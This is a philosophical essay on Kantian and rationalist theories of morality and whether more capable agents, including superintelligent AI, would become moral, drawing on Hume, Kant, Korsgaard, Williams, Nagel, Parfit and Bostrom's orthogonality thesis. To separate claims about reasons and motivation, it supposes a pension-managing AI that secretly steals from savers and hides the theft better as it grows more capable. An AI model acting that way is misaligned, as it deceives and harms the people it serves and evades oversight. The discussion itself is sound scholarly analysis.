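# Kantian and Rationalist Theories of Morality, and Whether Capable Agents Would Become Moral

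## Reason, desire and the claim that rational agents share moral ends

Moral rationalism is the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason, binding on rational agents whatever they desire. On this view, someone who cheats a business partner acts against reason even if the fraud gets them everything they hoped for. Immanuel Kant gave the view its best-known form in the 1780s. Christine Korsgaard has since rebuilt Kant's argument, and Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit argued by other routes that people have reasons that do not depend on their desires. Michael Smith (1988) divides rationalism into two claims. The first is that rationality places requirements on action beyond those it places on belief, and the second is that moral requirements reduce to these requirements on action. Opponents reject at least one of these claims.

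The dispute bears on whether a machine far more intelligent than any person would come to see that it should act morally, and whether it would then do so. Many people seem to expect that it would. In nine studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett (2026, *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*) found that people infer moral qualities from machine intelligence. In some of the studies, participants were told to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal an agent is working towards, but they still expected a more intelligent agent to know more about morality and to care more about helping others and avoiding harm. When an agent's intelligence suddenly increased in the story, the moral motivation participants expected of it rose about twice as much for an AI as for a human.

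That is evidence about people, of course, and the expectation might still be right. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), passes on an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong with it. (A good many of them were also among the people the regime persecuted, which weakens the example.)

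Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard statement of the opposite view. His orthogonality thesis says that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A final goal, or final end, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final end is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another that wants as many paperclips as possible. By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to whatever ends one has. An agent that wants only paperclips can be intelligent in this sense if it is good at getting them. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to include more, such as a sensitivity to what is worth wanting.

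Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he leaves open how hard each would be to build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values altogether, arguing that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

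### Hume on reason and passion

Bostrom's thesis resembles a doctrine of David Hume's, though Bostrom argues that his thesis does not depend on it. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume set out to prove that reason alone never moves the will and that it can never oppose passion in directing the will. Hume's term "passion" covers desires and aversions as well as emotions.

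Hume argues that people reason in two ways, by tracing relations among ideas, as in mathematics, and by learning from experience what causes what. He holds that neither can motivate action by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debt, so the arithmetic only directs an interest he already has. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another cannot concern a person who is indifferent to both. Hume infers that reason cannot restrain a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

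Hume also argues that to be contrary to reason is to misrepresent things, which a passion cannot do. A belief can be false because it represents how things are, but a passion, he thinks, represents nothing. A man's anger no more refers to something beyond itself than his thirst or his height does. People may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work, but in both cases the fault lies in the belief. Hume therefore writes that he would not be going against reason if he preferred "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger, or if he chose what he admitted to be his own lesser good.

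The argument about truth is the weaker of the two. Anger is usually directed at somebody over something, so it is not obvious that it represents nothing. The argument about impulses assumes without argument that reason only finds facts and connections, whereas a rationalist will say that reason also determines what people should aim at.

Hume's theory allows for unselfish desires. He lists benevolence and kindness to children among the instincts of human nature. He calls these passions "calm". They cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason, which is how he explains why reason often seems to restrain desire. If he is right, whether a very intelligent machine behaved well would depend on whether it had something like benevolence to begin with, because getting better at finding causes and effects would not make it benevolent.

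### Two theories that carry Hume's name

Philosophers now attach Hume's name to two theories, though they disagree about whether he held either. The Humean theory of motivation is a psychological claim that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. The Humean theory of reasons concerns justification, or what counts in favour of an act, and says that what an agent has reason to do depends on what it desires.

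Suppose a woman with an infection believes that an antibiotic would cure it, but has no desire to get well and no other desire that taking it would serve. According to the Humean theory of motivation, her belief alone will not lead her to take it. According to the Humean theory of reasons, she also has no reason to take it. Someone can accept the first theory and reject the second, holding that she will not take the antibiotic even though she has an excellent reason to, and that the problem is her lack of desire.

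In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith made one of the most careful attempts to show that rational agents would come to share ends. He accepted Hume's account of motivation but tied reasons to the desires people would have if they were free of ignorance, error and incoherence. He argued that everyone would then converge on the same desires, so reasons would not vary with what each person happens to want now. Richard Joyce objected that where people end up depends on the desires they start from. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith still defends moral rationalism and accepts Hume's account of motivation, but he calls his old route a dead end and looks for a new one in the nature of agency.

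The Humean theory of reasons makes trouble for morality in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) sets out three claims that are each attractive and cannot all be true:

- Some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they desire.
- If an act is wrong for someone, that person has a reason not to do it.
- A person has a reason only if some desire of theirs would be served by acting on it.

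Suppose a dictator orders a genocide and has no desire that holding back would serve. The third claim implies that he has no reason to hold back. The second then implies that the order is not wrong for him, which contradicts the first. Philippa Foot once gave up the link between wrongness and reasons. J. L. Mackie kept the link and concluded that all moral claims are false. Many philosophers would rather give up the Humean theory of reasons.

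### Williams's argument against external reasons

That theory is hard to give up because of an idea about motivation. According to *What's Special about Humeanism*, reasons should turn out to be the sort of thing that typically moves people. Bernard Williams built the most influential argument from this idea in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979).

Williams starts with what he calls an agent's motivational set, which includes desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation, none of which need be selfish. An internal reason depends on something in that set, while external reasons, if there are any, would hold whatever the set contained. In his account, a desire based on a false belief does not give a reason. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and has mistaken a bottle of petrol for gin, has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he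 has. Williams also counts more than finding means as deliberation. A person can work out how to fit several aims together or decide what would count as an entertaining evening. Imagining an outcome vividly may also make a person lose the desire for it or gain a new one.

His test case comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however well he thought it over. His family still insist that there is a reason for him to join. The argument that they are wrong runs as follows.

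1. If something is a reason for action, then people must sometimes be able to act for it, and it must then figure in an explanation of what they do.
2. An external reason cannot explain Owen's enlisting by itself, since it is supposed to hold even while he is unmoved. Something in his mind has to connect the two, and the likely candidate is a belief that family tradition is a reason to enlist. Williams grants that such a belief could move him.
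3. It matters how Owen comes by the belief. If his family's rhetoric sweeps him along, he has not discovered a reason. A defender of external reasons needs him to gain the new motive by deliberating correctly, whatever his motives were before.
4. Deliberation has to start from motives that he already has. If a sound route leads from those to enlisting, the reason was internal all along. If there is no such route, he has nothing to deliberate from.

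Williams concludes that statements of external reasons are false, or incoherent, or something else misleadingly expressed. One can still call an unmoved person cruel or selfish, but calling him irrational as well is, in Williams's word, "bluff". Williams holds that people with only egoistic motives are not necessarily irrational in not pursuing other ends.

The usual objection to Williams is that he assumes what he needs to prove. On the standard reading, he holds that a fact is a reason for someone only if it can move them, and that it can move them only through something already in their motivational set. Stephen Finlay (2009) shows in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* how much this argument depends on what "can" means. If it means "would, if they were ideally rational", almost everyone agrees that reasons can move people, but the motive need not be there already. Perhaps a callous man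 falls short of full rationality precisely because he lacks concern for others. If it means "would, after sound deliberation from the motives they have", the motive must have some basis in the set, but a believer in external reasons never agreed that all reasons move people in that way. Korsgaard and Parfit are among those who raise this objection, and Parfit (1997) even holds that all reasons are external.

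Finlay thinks the standard reading gets Williams wrong. On his reading, Williams starts by analysing the concept of a reason. On this analysis, to believe that a fact is a reason for you to act just is to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. Any such explanation must involve your own dispositions, so there are no external reasons, and the argument does not need the Humean theory of motivation. The analysis seems to be the right place to challenge the argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests, a reason might instead explain why the act would be a good thing to do, and that explanation need not mention anyone's motives.

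Williams was more open to Kant's view than his conclusion suggests. Finlay points to later writings in which Williams agrees with Korsgaard that if all agents have a faculty of practical reason that, properly used, would lead them to be moved by some consideration, then that consideration is an internal reason for all of them. Kantians believe that there is such a faculty and that it leads to morality.

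### Four claims

The question about the machine runs several claims together, and they need separate names.

- The authority claim: every rational agent has reason to act morally, whether or not it is moved to.
- The motivation claim: an agent would be moved to act morally if it were fully rational.
- The belief claim: agents who reflected under ideal conditions would come to hold similar beliefs about reasons and morality.
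- The capability prediction: as agents become more capable, their actual final ends come closer to moral ones.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. For example, an AI system that manages pension savings might have enlarging its own account as its only final end, and be able to steal without anyone noticing. The pensioners' hardship may be a reason for it not to steal, but if full rationality does not include caring about hardship, the system could know every relevant fact, reason flawlessly and remain unmoved. The authority claim would then be true and the motivation claim false. Alternatively, full rationality might stop any such system from stealing, but two of them could still disagree permanently, after ideal reflection, about why they should not steal. One might believe that theft breaks a duty to each saver, and the other that only the total of suffering counts.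 In that case the motivation claim would be true and the belief claim false. Finally, every system that reflected under ideal conditions might agree about what pensioners are owed and why, but this one might never reflect in that way because doing so adds nothing to its account. If it stole more and hid the theft better as its skill grew, the capability prediction would be false even though the belief claim was true.

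The authority, motivation and belief claims belong to moral philosophy, since they concern what reasons there are and what agents would want or believe under conditions that actual machines may never meet. The capability prediction is about actual agents, and its truth depends on how people build and train them. It is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could be possible even if the machines people build become kinder as they become more capable.

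The forecast could also come true for reasons unrelated to Kant or Hume. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that, among current AI systems, the more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety training, and add that a highly capable model without such training does not show the same agreement.

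## Kant and Korsgaard: the moral law as a requirement of rational agency

Kant tried to show that reason can move people to act without help from any desire, which Hume thought impossible. Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) starts from the assumption that a moral law would have to bind with absolute necessity, and so would have to bind every rational being. The command not to lie, for example, could not hold for human beings alone. Kant therefore looks for the basis of morality only in the idea of a rational being with a will, and not in anything peculiar to human nature, such as sympathy.

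### From a rational will to the moral law

Kant writes that everything in nature happens according to laws, but only a rational being acts on its idea of a law. A stone simply falls, whereas a woman who saves a tenth of her wages follows a rule she could state. Kant calls such a rule a maxim, and he calls the capacity to act on principles a will.

A hypothetical imperative requires an action as a means to something the agent wants, so anyone can escape it by giving up that end. A moral requirement would have to be categorical, meaning it would hold whatever the agent wanted. Kant thinks this settles its content. Because a categorical imperative depends on no particular end, it cannot require people to bring about any particular thing, so it can require only that their maxims have the form of a law. He concludes that the categorical imperative is to act only on maxims that one can at the same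 time will to be universal laws. Critics including Bruce Aune and Allen Wood think Kant has not justified this last step. One can agree that maxims must conform to whatever laws bind all rational beings and still doubt that the way to find those laws is to ask what a person can will for everybody.

Kant's best example is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he cannot. His maxim is to make such promises whenever he is short of money. If it were a law of nature that everyone in need did this, nobody would believe the promises, and he could not get a loan by making one. His plan works only if other people generally follow the rule he is breaking. Kant distinguishes this test from prudence. The lie might well benefit the man, and the test does not depend on whether one more lie would in fact damage trust.

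Kant's argument is weaker in another example, in which a prosperous man decides never to help anyone. Kant admits that a world where everyone followed this maxim could exist, but says that the man cannot will it, because he may someday need help himself. An agent powerful enough never to need help would seem able to will it. In a footnote criticising the Golden Rule, Kant remarks that many people would happily go without help if that excused them from giving it.

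Kant has another formula that does not depend on need: treat humanity, in yourself and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means rational nature, not the biological species. He argues that each rational being necessarily regards its own existence as an end in itself, for a reason that holds equally for every other rational being. The man who makes the lying promise uses the lender merely as a means, because the lender could not possibly agree to being treated that way.

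Kant acknowledges that all this shows only what morality would require if it were not an illusion. In the last part of the *Groundwork*, he tries to show, roughly as follows, that the moral law really is binding.

1. A rational will is a kind of cause, and it acts on principles.
2. Causes work according to laws, so even a free will must have a law.
3. A free will acts independently of outside causes, and Kant counts the agent's own inclinations among these.
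4. Its law must therefore be one that it gives itself. Kant calls this autonomy.
5. If the will took the content of its law from some object of desire, the desire would be in control. The law can therefore demand only that maxims be fit to serve as universal laws, which is the categorical imperative.
6. Every rational being with a will must think of itself as free when it acts, and the laws of freedom bind such a being just as if someone had proved it free.
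7. The moral law therefore binds every rational being with a will.

Kant summarises the first five steps as "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same". The sixth step relies on a comparison between deciding what to do and judging what is true. A juror who believed that a drug had produced her verdict could not regard it as her own conclusion from the evidence. Kant thinks that people making decisions must likewise see themselves as the source of those decisions.

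The fifth step seems the weakest. It is not clear why a free will could not adopt a law with definite content, such as to seek its own advantage, without a desire forcing the choice. Kant worries instead that the argument is circular, since people may assume that they are free only because they already think of themselves as under moral laws. He replies that a person can take two standpoints. When she observes her own behaviour, she sees events that desires cause, but when she reasons, she has to place herself in a "world of understanding" whose laws come from reason alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, many commentators now read this as a claim about two ways of thinking of one world, which makes it easier to believe. This reading also makes it harder to see why the law of one standpoint should overrule the desires that appear from the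 other.

Kant concedes that even if the argument succeeds, no human being can explain how pure reason moves anyone to act. He thinks it is enough to show that nobody can prove that pure reason cannot do so.

### The holy will and the fact of reason

Kant's theory includes an agent that always acts morally, which he calls a holy will. His example is God. The same moral law holds for a holy will as for a human one, but the word "ought" does not apply to a holy will, because it already wills what the law requires. Human beings have needs and inclinations that can conflict with the law, so they experience it as a command. Kant describes the moral "ought" as what people would necessarily will if they were purely rational.

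The holy will differs from a human will because it has no incentives that could conflict with the moral law, not because it is more intelligent. A person who became much better at prediction and planning would not, by that alone, lose any such incentives.

In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant changes his account of the moral law's authority and says that no deduction can prove the law. People are simply conscious of it, and he calls this consciousness a "fact of reason" because they cannot derive it from anything they knew beforehand, including their freedom. He now infers their freedom from the law. Kant imagines a man whose prince threatens to execute him unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he must admit that he could, and he knows this only because he is aware that he ought to.

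This is persuasive to someone who already feels that he ought to refuse, but it gives an agent without that awareness no premise from which to reason to morality. Scholars disagree about how far Kant was retreating, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that he was never mainly addressing people who doubt that they have any reason to be moral. Whether his argument addresses such doubts would matter for a machine that had them or had never considered the question.

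### Why cleverness is not enough

Kant thought that skill alone does little for a person's character. He wrote that a physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are of equal worth as instructions, since each serves its purpose perfectly. In his view, self-control and calm reflection are good only in someone with a good will. A scoundrel's coolness makes him "far more dangerous" and also more abominable.

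Kant also does not think that people need much intelligence to see what duty requires. In the *Groundwork*, he argues that an ordinary person is as likely to judge rightly as a philosopher, who may be confused by irrelevant considerations. He also describes a natural tendency to argue against strict duties and adjust them to fit one's wishes, and more intelligent people would presumably be better at this.

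In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), Kant distinguishes the capacity to use reason in the service of other incentives, such as the wish to be as well off as one's neighbours, from the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient incentive in itself. He argues in a footnote that the second does not come with the first. The most rational being in the world might calculate very carefully how to get as much as possible of what it wanted, and never suspect that there was a moral law. If the law were not given within us, he adds, no amount of subtle reasoning would produce it.

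That being sounds much like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Kant can consistently allow for it only because, in his main argument, a "rational being with a will" is a being whose reason can move it to act independently of its inclinations, which takes more than excellent planning. A machine's skill at getting what it wanted would not show whether it was such a being.

Kant thinks human beings have this capacity and still act badly. According to his doctrine of radical evil, they are conscious of the moral law but make self-love the condition of obeying it. He holds that people freely choose this wrong order of priorities, and he blames neither natural desires nor a corruption of reason itself. Yet he also thinks that the tendency to choose it is universal among humans and that nobody can explain its ultimate ground. Someone with these priorities may behave impeccably, for instance by always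 telling the truth because it spares him the trouble of keeping his lies consistent.

Henry Sidgwick objected that Kant uses "freedom" in two senses, because a will that is free only when it obeys the moral law cannot freely choose evil. The usual defence is that a free will is bound by the law but can still disobey it. This answers the objection, but it also means that Kant's proof, even if sound, does not show how any free agent will behave.

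### Korsgaard on doubts about practical reason

Korsgaard's *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) distinguishes two doubts about practical reason. Content skepticism is doubt about whether reason by itself gives any guidance on what to do or aim at. Motivational skepticism is doubt about whether reason could move anyone to act, whatever guidance it gave. Hume's followers often use motivational skepticism as an argument against Kant, but Korsgaard argues that it has no force independent of content skepticism.

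Korsgaard's argument starts from a requirement she shares with Williams, that a reason must be capable of motivating rational people. She points out that a reason may still fail to motivate people who are not being rational at the time. A man with toothache may want it cured and know that a dentist would cure it, but stay at home out of fear. Reason still requires him to take the means to his end, but fear has interfered with his rationality, as rage, grief or depression might. Similarly, logic has authority over belief even though people sometimes accept the premises of an argument and fail to accept its conclusion.

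The same holds for moral requirements if they are requirements of reason. A person's indifference to these requirements would not be evidence against them, because the person might be failing to be rational, like the frightened man. To rule this out, a skeptic has to establish content skepticism, the view that reason contains no such requirements. Hume's own argument depends on this view, because he assumes that reason only finds facts and connections.

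I think the main thing to notice about this result is how little it promises, but that is not a criticism Korsgaard would reject.

The paper does not answer content skepticism, because it does not produce any unconditional principles of reason. It shows only that Kantians may look for such principles without first proving that they move people. It also gives no grounds for expecting actual agents to be moved by them, since rational considerations motivate us only insofar as we are rational.

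### From reflection to the value of humanity

Korsgaard tried to supply the missing content in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Her theory is constructivist, meaning that she treats moral truths as the results of correct practical reasoning rather than as facts that exist independently of it.

Korsgaard begins with self-consciousness. A person who feels a strong desire can step back and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Feeling the desire again cannot settle this, so she needs a principle that tells her which desires to act on. Korsgaard agrees with Kant that a free will must have a law, but she concedes that this requirement leaves the law's content open. An agent might make it her law to follow the desire of the moment, or to do whatever best served her own life as a whole.

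Korsgaard fills the gap with what she calls a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Someone may think of herself as a mother, a nurse or a citizen. These identities give her reasons to act, and they obligate her not to do anything that would mean ceasing to be the person she takes herself to be.

Most such identities are accidents of birth and circumstance, and people can shed them. But a reflective being needs some identity, because without one it would have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard argues that this need comes from being human, in Kant's sense of a being that acts on reasons. Anyone who treats her particular identities as a source of reasons must therefore value her own humanity, because her humanity is what makes those identities matter. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values humanity in herself must value it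 in others.

G. A. Cohen, replying in the same volume, asked about a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, and whose identity seems to oblige him to do terrible things. Korsgaard accepts that he is in a sense obliged, but thinks that he would have to give up the role if he reflected far enough, because it conflicts with the value of humanity, on which its authority depends. This reply succeeds only if the last two steps of her argument do.

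### Testing the argument

Allan Gibbard's *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999) challenges both steps with the example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, plans well, and has thought through everything he values without finding any conflict. Gibbard sees no inconsistency that would force Caligula to change. Korsgaard would deny that such a person is fully coherent, so the example does not refute her, but she has to say exactly where he contradicts himself.

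Korsgaard would say that Caligula treats his aims as worth pursuing because he has chosen them. On her view, he thereby treats his own power of choice as valuable, and his victims have the same power and so the same value. Caligula could answer that he tortures people because he values their suffering, and that he has no view about the value of choice. Needing some practical identity to act does not obviously commit him to valuing that need, any more than needing oxygen to think commits a mathematician to valuing oxygen for its own sake.

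In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), Sharon Street argues that this step must fail. She is a constructivist too, but a Humean one. In her view, people can question any of their values by appeal to their other values, but if they set all of them aside at once and ask what to value, no standard remains that could make one answer better than another. On this view, what someone has reason to do depends on the values she starts with, and a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture. Street thinks that a real creature of this kind would be very unlike any human being, which is somewhat reassuring about people but much less so about agents that did not evolve as people did.

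Even if Caligula has to value his own humanity, it may give reasons only to him, as the egoist's happiness gives reasons only to the egoist. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public. She draws on Wittgenstein's argument that a language only one person could understand is impossible, and claims that reasons, like meanings, are essentially shareable. Suppose a stranger is tormenting you, and you ask how he would like it if someone did the same to him. He will see that he would resent it and would think the other person had a reason to stop. He then has to admit that your objection gives him a reason to stop too.

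Korsgaard's comparison with language doesn't seem to show that understanding another person's reasons gives us a reason to help. Two chess players can each see why the other wants to protect her queen without acquiring a reason to help her do it. Korsgaard's stranger does feel the force of the question, as most people would, but perhaps this is because he already cares a little about others, in which case Hume could explain his reaction equally well.

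In later work, especially *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard bases her argument more on the nature of action. This makes her a constitutivist, someone who holds that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of what it is to act. She thinks an action that fails to unify the agent is defective as an action, just as a house that does not keep out the rain is defective by the standard of what houses are for. In her view, agents unify themselves by following the categorical imperative.

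In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch objects that someone could accept all of this without caring about being an agent. If being an agent requires certain aims, he could instead be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without those aims. Strictly speaking, he would not perform actions, but he may not care. Constitutivists such as Luca Ferrero reply that agency is inescapable, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, which only agents do. Enoch answered in *Shmagency Revisited* (2011) that being unable to escape agency does not give anyone a reason to pursue its aims, just as being unable to leave a game does not give a player a reason to play it well.

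Ferrero's reply works best against a person who asks the question. It would not apply to a system that pursued its goal effectively and never asked whether it had reason to. Even when someone does ask, constitutivists still have to show that deliberating commits that person to morality and not just to something less demanding, such as consistency.

### What Kant and Korsgaard claim

Kant makes the authority claim for every being whose reason can be practical by itself. He also makes the motivation claim, since a will wholly governed by reason would necessarily follow the law. He accepts something like the belief claim for human beings. The *Groundwork* holds that even the worst scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning, wishes he were a better man when shown examples of honesty and kindness. But this agreement comes from an awareness of the law that human beings already have, and the footnote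 in *Religion* allows that very intelligent beings could lack it. Kant does not make the capability prediction, and his remarks about the scoundrel's coolness count against it.

Korsgaard's 1986 paper defends only a link between the authority and motivation claims: if moral requirements are requirements of reason, then rational people will be moved by them insofar as they are rational. *The Sources of Normativity* asserts both claims for all reflective agents and comes close to the belief claim, because Korsgaard expects anyone who reflects far enough to arrive at the value of humanity. She makes no capability prediction either. Her Mafioso could become far better at running his business without reflecting far enough to leave it.

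## Nagel and Parfit: reasons that do not depend on desires

Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) shares Kant's aim of showing that reason can move people by itself, but its argument does not rest on freedom or on what people must value in order to act. Nagel starts from two ordinary thoughts that each person can have, that she exists at many times and that she is one person among many. He argues that anyone who really accepts them has reason to provide for her own future and to help other people. He calls people altruistic whenever another person's interest influences what they do simply because it gives them a reason. This includes small acts, such as moving a bag so that a stranger can sit down, as well as heroic sacrifice.

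### Desires that come from reasons

Nagel first addresses the Humean theory of motivation. He concedes that whenever people pursue a goal, they can be said to want it. But he distinguishes desires that simply come over a person, such as hunger, from desires a person has for a reason, such as wanting to go shopping after finding the fridge empty. He calls the second kind motivated desires.

Humeans can accept this, because the desire to shop comes from hunger, which is an unmotivated desire. Nagel asks whether every motivated desire must ultimately come from an unmotivated one. Suppose a man of thirty pays into a pension because he believes he will need the money at seventy. It follows that he wants to be comfortable at seventy. According to Nagel, this may follow only because the thought of his future needs has moved him. His being moved then logically requires that he have this desire, but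 the desire need not have caused anything.

Philippa Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy all endorsed this argument. Charles Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, thinks it bewitched them. He argues that it defeats at most one rather silly argument for Hume's view, and only if "desire" is not the name of a cause. The objection seems right. If lightning started a fire, it follows that there was lightning, but the lightning still caused the fire. Nagel has shown that Humeans cannot prove their view just by pointing out that every action comes with a desire, but he has not shown that the belief alone produced the action.

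### Learning Italian

Nagel illustrates prudence with a person who is going to Italy and will need to speak Italian there. Most people would say that she has a reason to start learning now. Piper, in *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, explains that Nagel treats the trip as a timeless reason. It will be a reason for her to speak Italian when she arrives, so it is already a reason to enrol in a beginners' class. A dated reason would hold only while she had the need or the desire.

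If she accepted only dated reasons, she would know in March that she was going to have a reason to speak Italian in July, but this would carry no weight with her unless she happened to care about it in March. Nagel thinks she would be cut off from her own future. The word "now" only marks her position in time. If she sees the present as one time among others equally real, she can also judge, from no particular point in time, that her being in Italy in July is a reason to speak Italian then. Nagel argues that she must accept this as a justification whenever she considers it, and that it can then move her to study in March.

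A Humean will reply that someone can believe July is as real as March and still not care about it. Nagel's claim that future times are equally real does not rule this out. His conclusion about prudence is easier to believe than his argument for it, because nearly everyone already thinks that complete indifference to one's own future is irrational. Far fewer people think that indifference to others is irrational, so his conclusion about altruism depends more on his argument.

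### One person among others

Nagel next applies his argument about times to persons. An agent-relative reason is a reason for a particular person, and a full statement of it refers back to that person, as in "everyone has reason to promote her own happiness". An agent-neutral reason is a reason for anyone to promote the thing in question, whoever benefits. In 1970 Nagel held that all genuine reasons are agent-neutral. His example is a man about to step on Nagel's gouty toes.

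1. Nagel judges that he has a reason to move his foot. In making this judgement he accepts a justification for moving it, or for wanting it moved. Nagel calls this acceptance the judgement's motivational content. It does not guarantee that he will act, but if he does, it is enough to explain why.
2. If he sees himself as one person among others equally real, he can also describe the situation without saying which person he is. He then judges that T. N. has a reason to move his foot.
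3. The further thought "I am T. N." tells him only where he is in the world he has just described.
4. Suppose that the impersonal judgement had no motivational content. He would then accept a justification when he thought of himself as "I", but not when he thought of the same man as one person among many. Nagel calls this practical solipsism. It does not deny that other people exist, but it gives the first-person view a standing that no impersonal view of anyone could have.
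5. The impersonal judgement must therefore have the same motivational content. But then it accepts a justification for wanting T. N.'s toes to be spared, whoever T. N. is. The man with the heel has that reason too.

Nagel supports this by asking a tormentor, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", a question Korsgaard later adopted. In *The Reasons We Can Share*, Korsgaard (1993) explains that anyone who would expect a stranger to stop tormenting him knows that he is just somebody or other to the stranger. So he already judges impersonally, treating his reasons as having force simply because they are a person's reasons.

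Piper worries that Nagel's argument proves too much, because it seems to require altruism in every case. Nagel can reply that a person's own interests matter too. But they would matter to her no more than anyone else's, which is still very demanding.

### Sturgeon's objection and Nagel's retreat

Nicholas Sturgeon attacked the fourth step in 1974, and William Thomas (2026) sets out Sturgeon's main criticism in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*. To show that agent-relative reasons lose their motivational content when someone states them impersonally, Nagel has to assume that a judgement about reasons has motivational content for a person only if he recognises that it concerns his own reasons or implies something about them. Nagel also has to assume that anyone who takes up the impersonal standpoint must set aside his knowledge of who he is. Together these assumptions imply that no impersonal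 judgement has motivational content for anyone, even when the reason is agent-neutral, so agent-relative reasons are no worse off than the agent-neutral reasons Nagel wanted to replace them with.

Sturgeon gives an example from baseball. A player may believe that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second. If he knows that he is that runner, the belief can move him, even though he thinks that only the runner has this reason and that the fielders have every reason to stop him. This is not solipsistic. The player has to know that he is the runner to act on the belief, just as a visitor to a building has to know where she is standing to use a map that shows everyone the way out.

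Thomas tries to rescue Nagel's conclusion with a different argument. He imagines an observer who knows every fact about everyone's experience, including how it feels to be each person, and who then wakes up as one of them. Thomas argues that the observer learns nothing new, so the thought "this happiness is mine" adds no information that could justify favouring it. But an egoist can say that people have reason to give special weight to their own lives without claiming to have discovered an extra fact. Whether a reason can refer back to the person who has it in this way is the question in dispute.

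Nagel retreated from this position in two stages. In a postscript to the book, he said that his argument showed only that every agent-relative reason has a corresponding agent-neutral one, and he allowed that the agent-relative reason might keep some force of its own. By *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he had decided that some agent-relative reasons have no agent-neutral counterpart. A man who longs to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to climb it even if no one else has a reason to help him. A parent may care most about her own child's happiness without thinking that her child matters more than other children. Nagel also came to think that people have reasons not to lie or kill even when doing so would have better results.

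Thomas says that Nagel gave up the argument because of Sturgeon's criticism. Korsgaard believes that Nagel was responding to a worry familiar from Bernard Williams, that someone who gave impartial weight to everything would have no room for the projects and attachments that make her life her own. Both explanations could be true, since Sturgeon criticized the argument and Williams's worry is about its conclusion.

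Nagel retreats from his earlier position in *The View from Nowhere*, but he still maintains that suffering is "a bad thing, period, and not just for the sufferer". He argues that a pain seems just as dreadful when a person thinks about it without thinking of it as hers, so anyone has a reason to want it to stop. This argument no longer depends on showing that selfish people are solipsists. Nagel came to accept that someone who preferred the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger might not be contradicting himself or expecting anything false. He still thinks such a person is unreasonable, and he finds the existence of some objective values more credible than the alternative. This position is more plausible than his earlier one, but it gives him much less to say to someone who finds the alternative credible.

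### Parfit's argument from agony

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit used a similar parallel between times and persons to argue against egoism. Richard Yetter Chappell gives a simple version of the argument in *Parfit's Ethics*. An egoist thinks it is irrational to care less about a pain merely because it will come later. She may explain that the later pain will feel just as bad when it comes, but other people's pains feel just as bad too. If she replies that those pains are not hers, someone who cares only about the present can reply that next year's pain is not happening now. Parfit concluded that a theory of rationality should be neutral about both times and persons, or else relative to both.

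This leaves the person who recognises only the reasons his present desires give him. Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) argues that he is wrong. Parfit holds that reasons are object-given, meaning that they come from features of the things people might want or do. For example, the fact that a medicine would relieve someone's pain is a reason to want it and to take it. Parfit argues against desire-based theories, which he calls subjective theories. These are versions of the Humean theory of reasons that count only the desires an agent has now, or would have now after informed and careful deliberation.

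His main argument against such theories runs as follows.

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it.
2. Someone might know that an event would cause him agony later and, even after ideal deliberation, have no present desire that avoiding it would serve.
3. Desire-based theories imply that this person has no reason to want to avoid the agony or to try to avoid it.
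4. Desire-based theories are therefore false.

The argument has an advantage over the case of the dictator who has no desire that would be served by sparing his victims. Many Humeans are willing to say that he has no reason to spare them, but it is much harder to say that someone has no reason to avoid his own agony.

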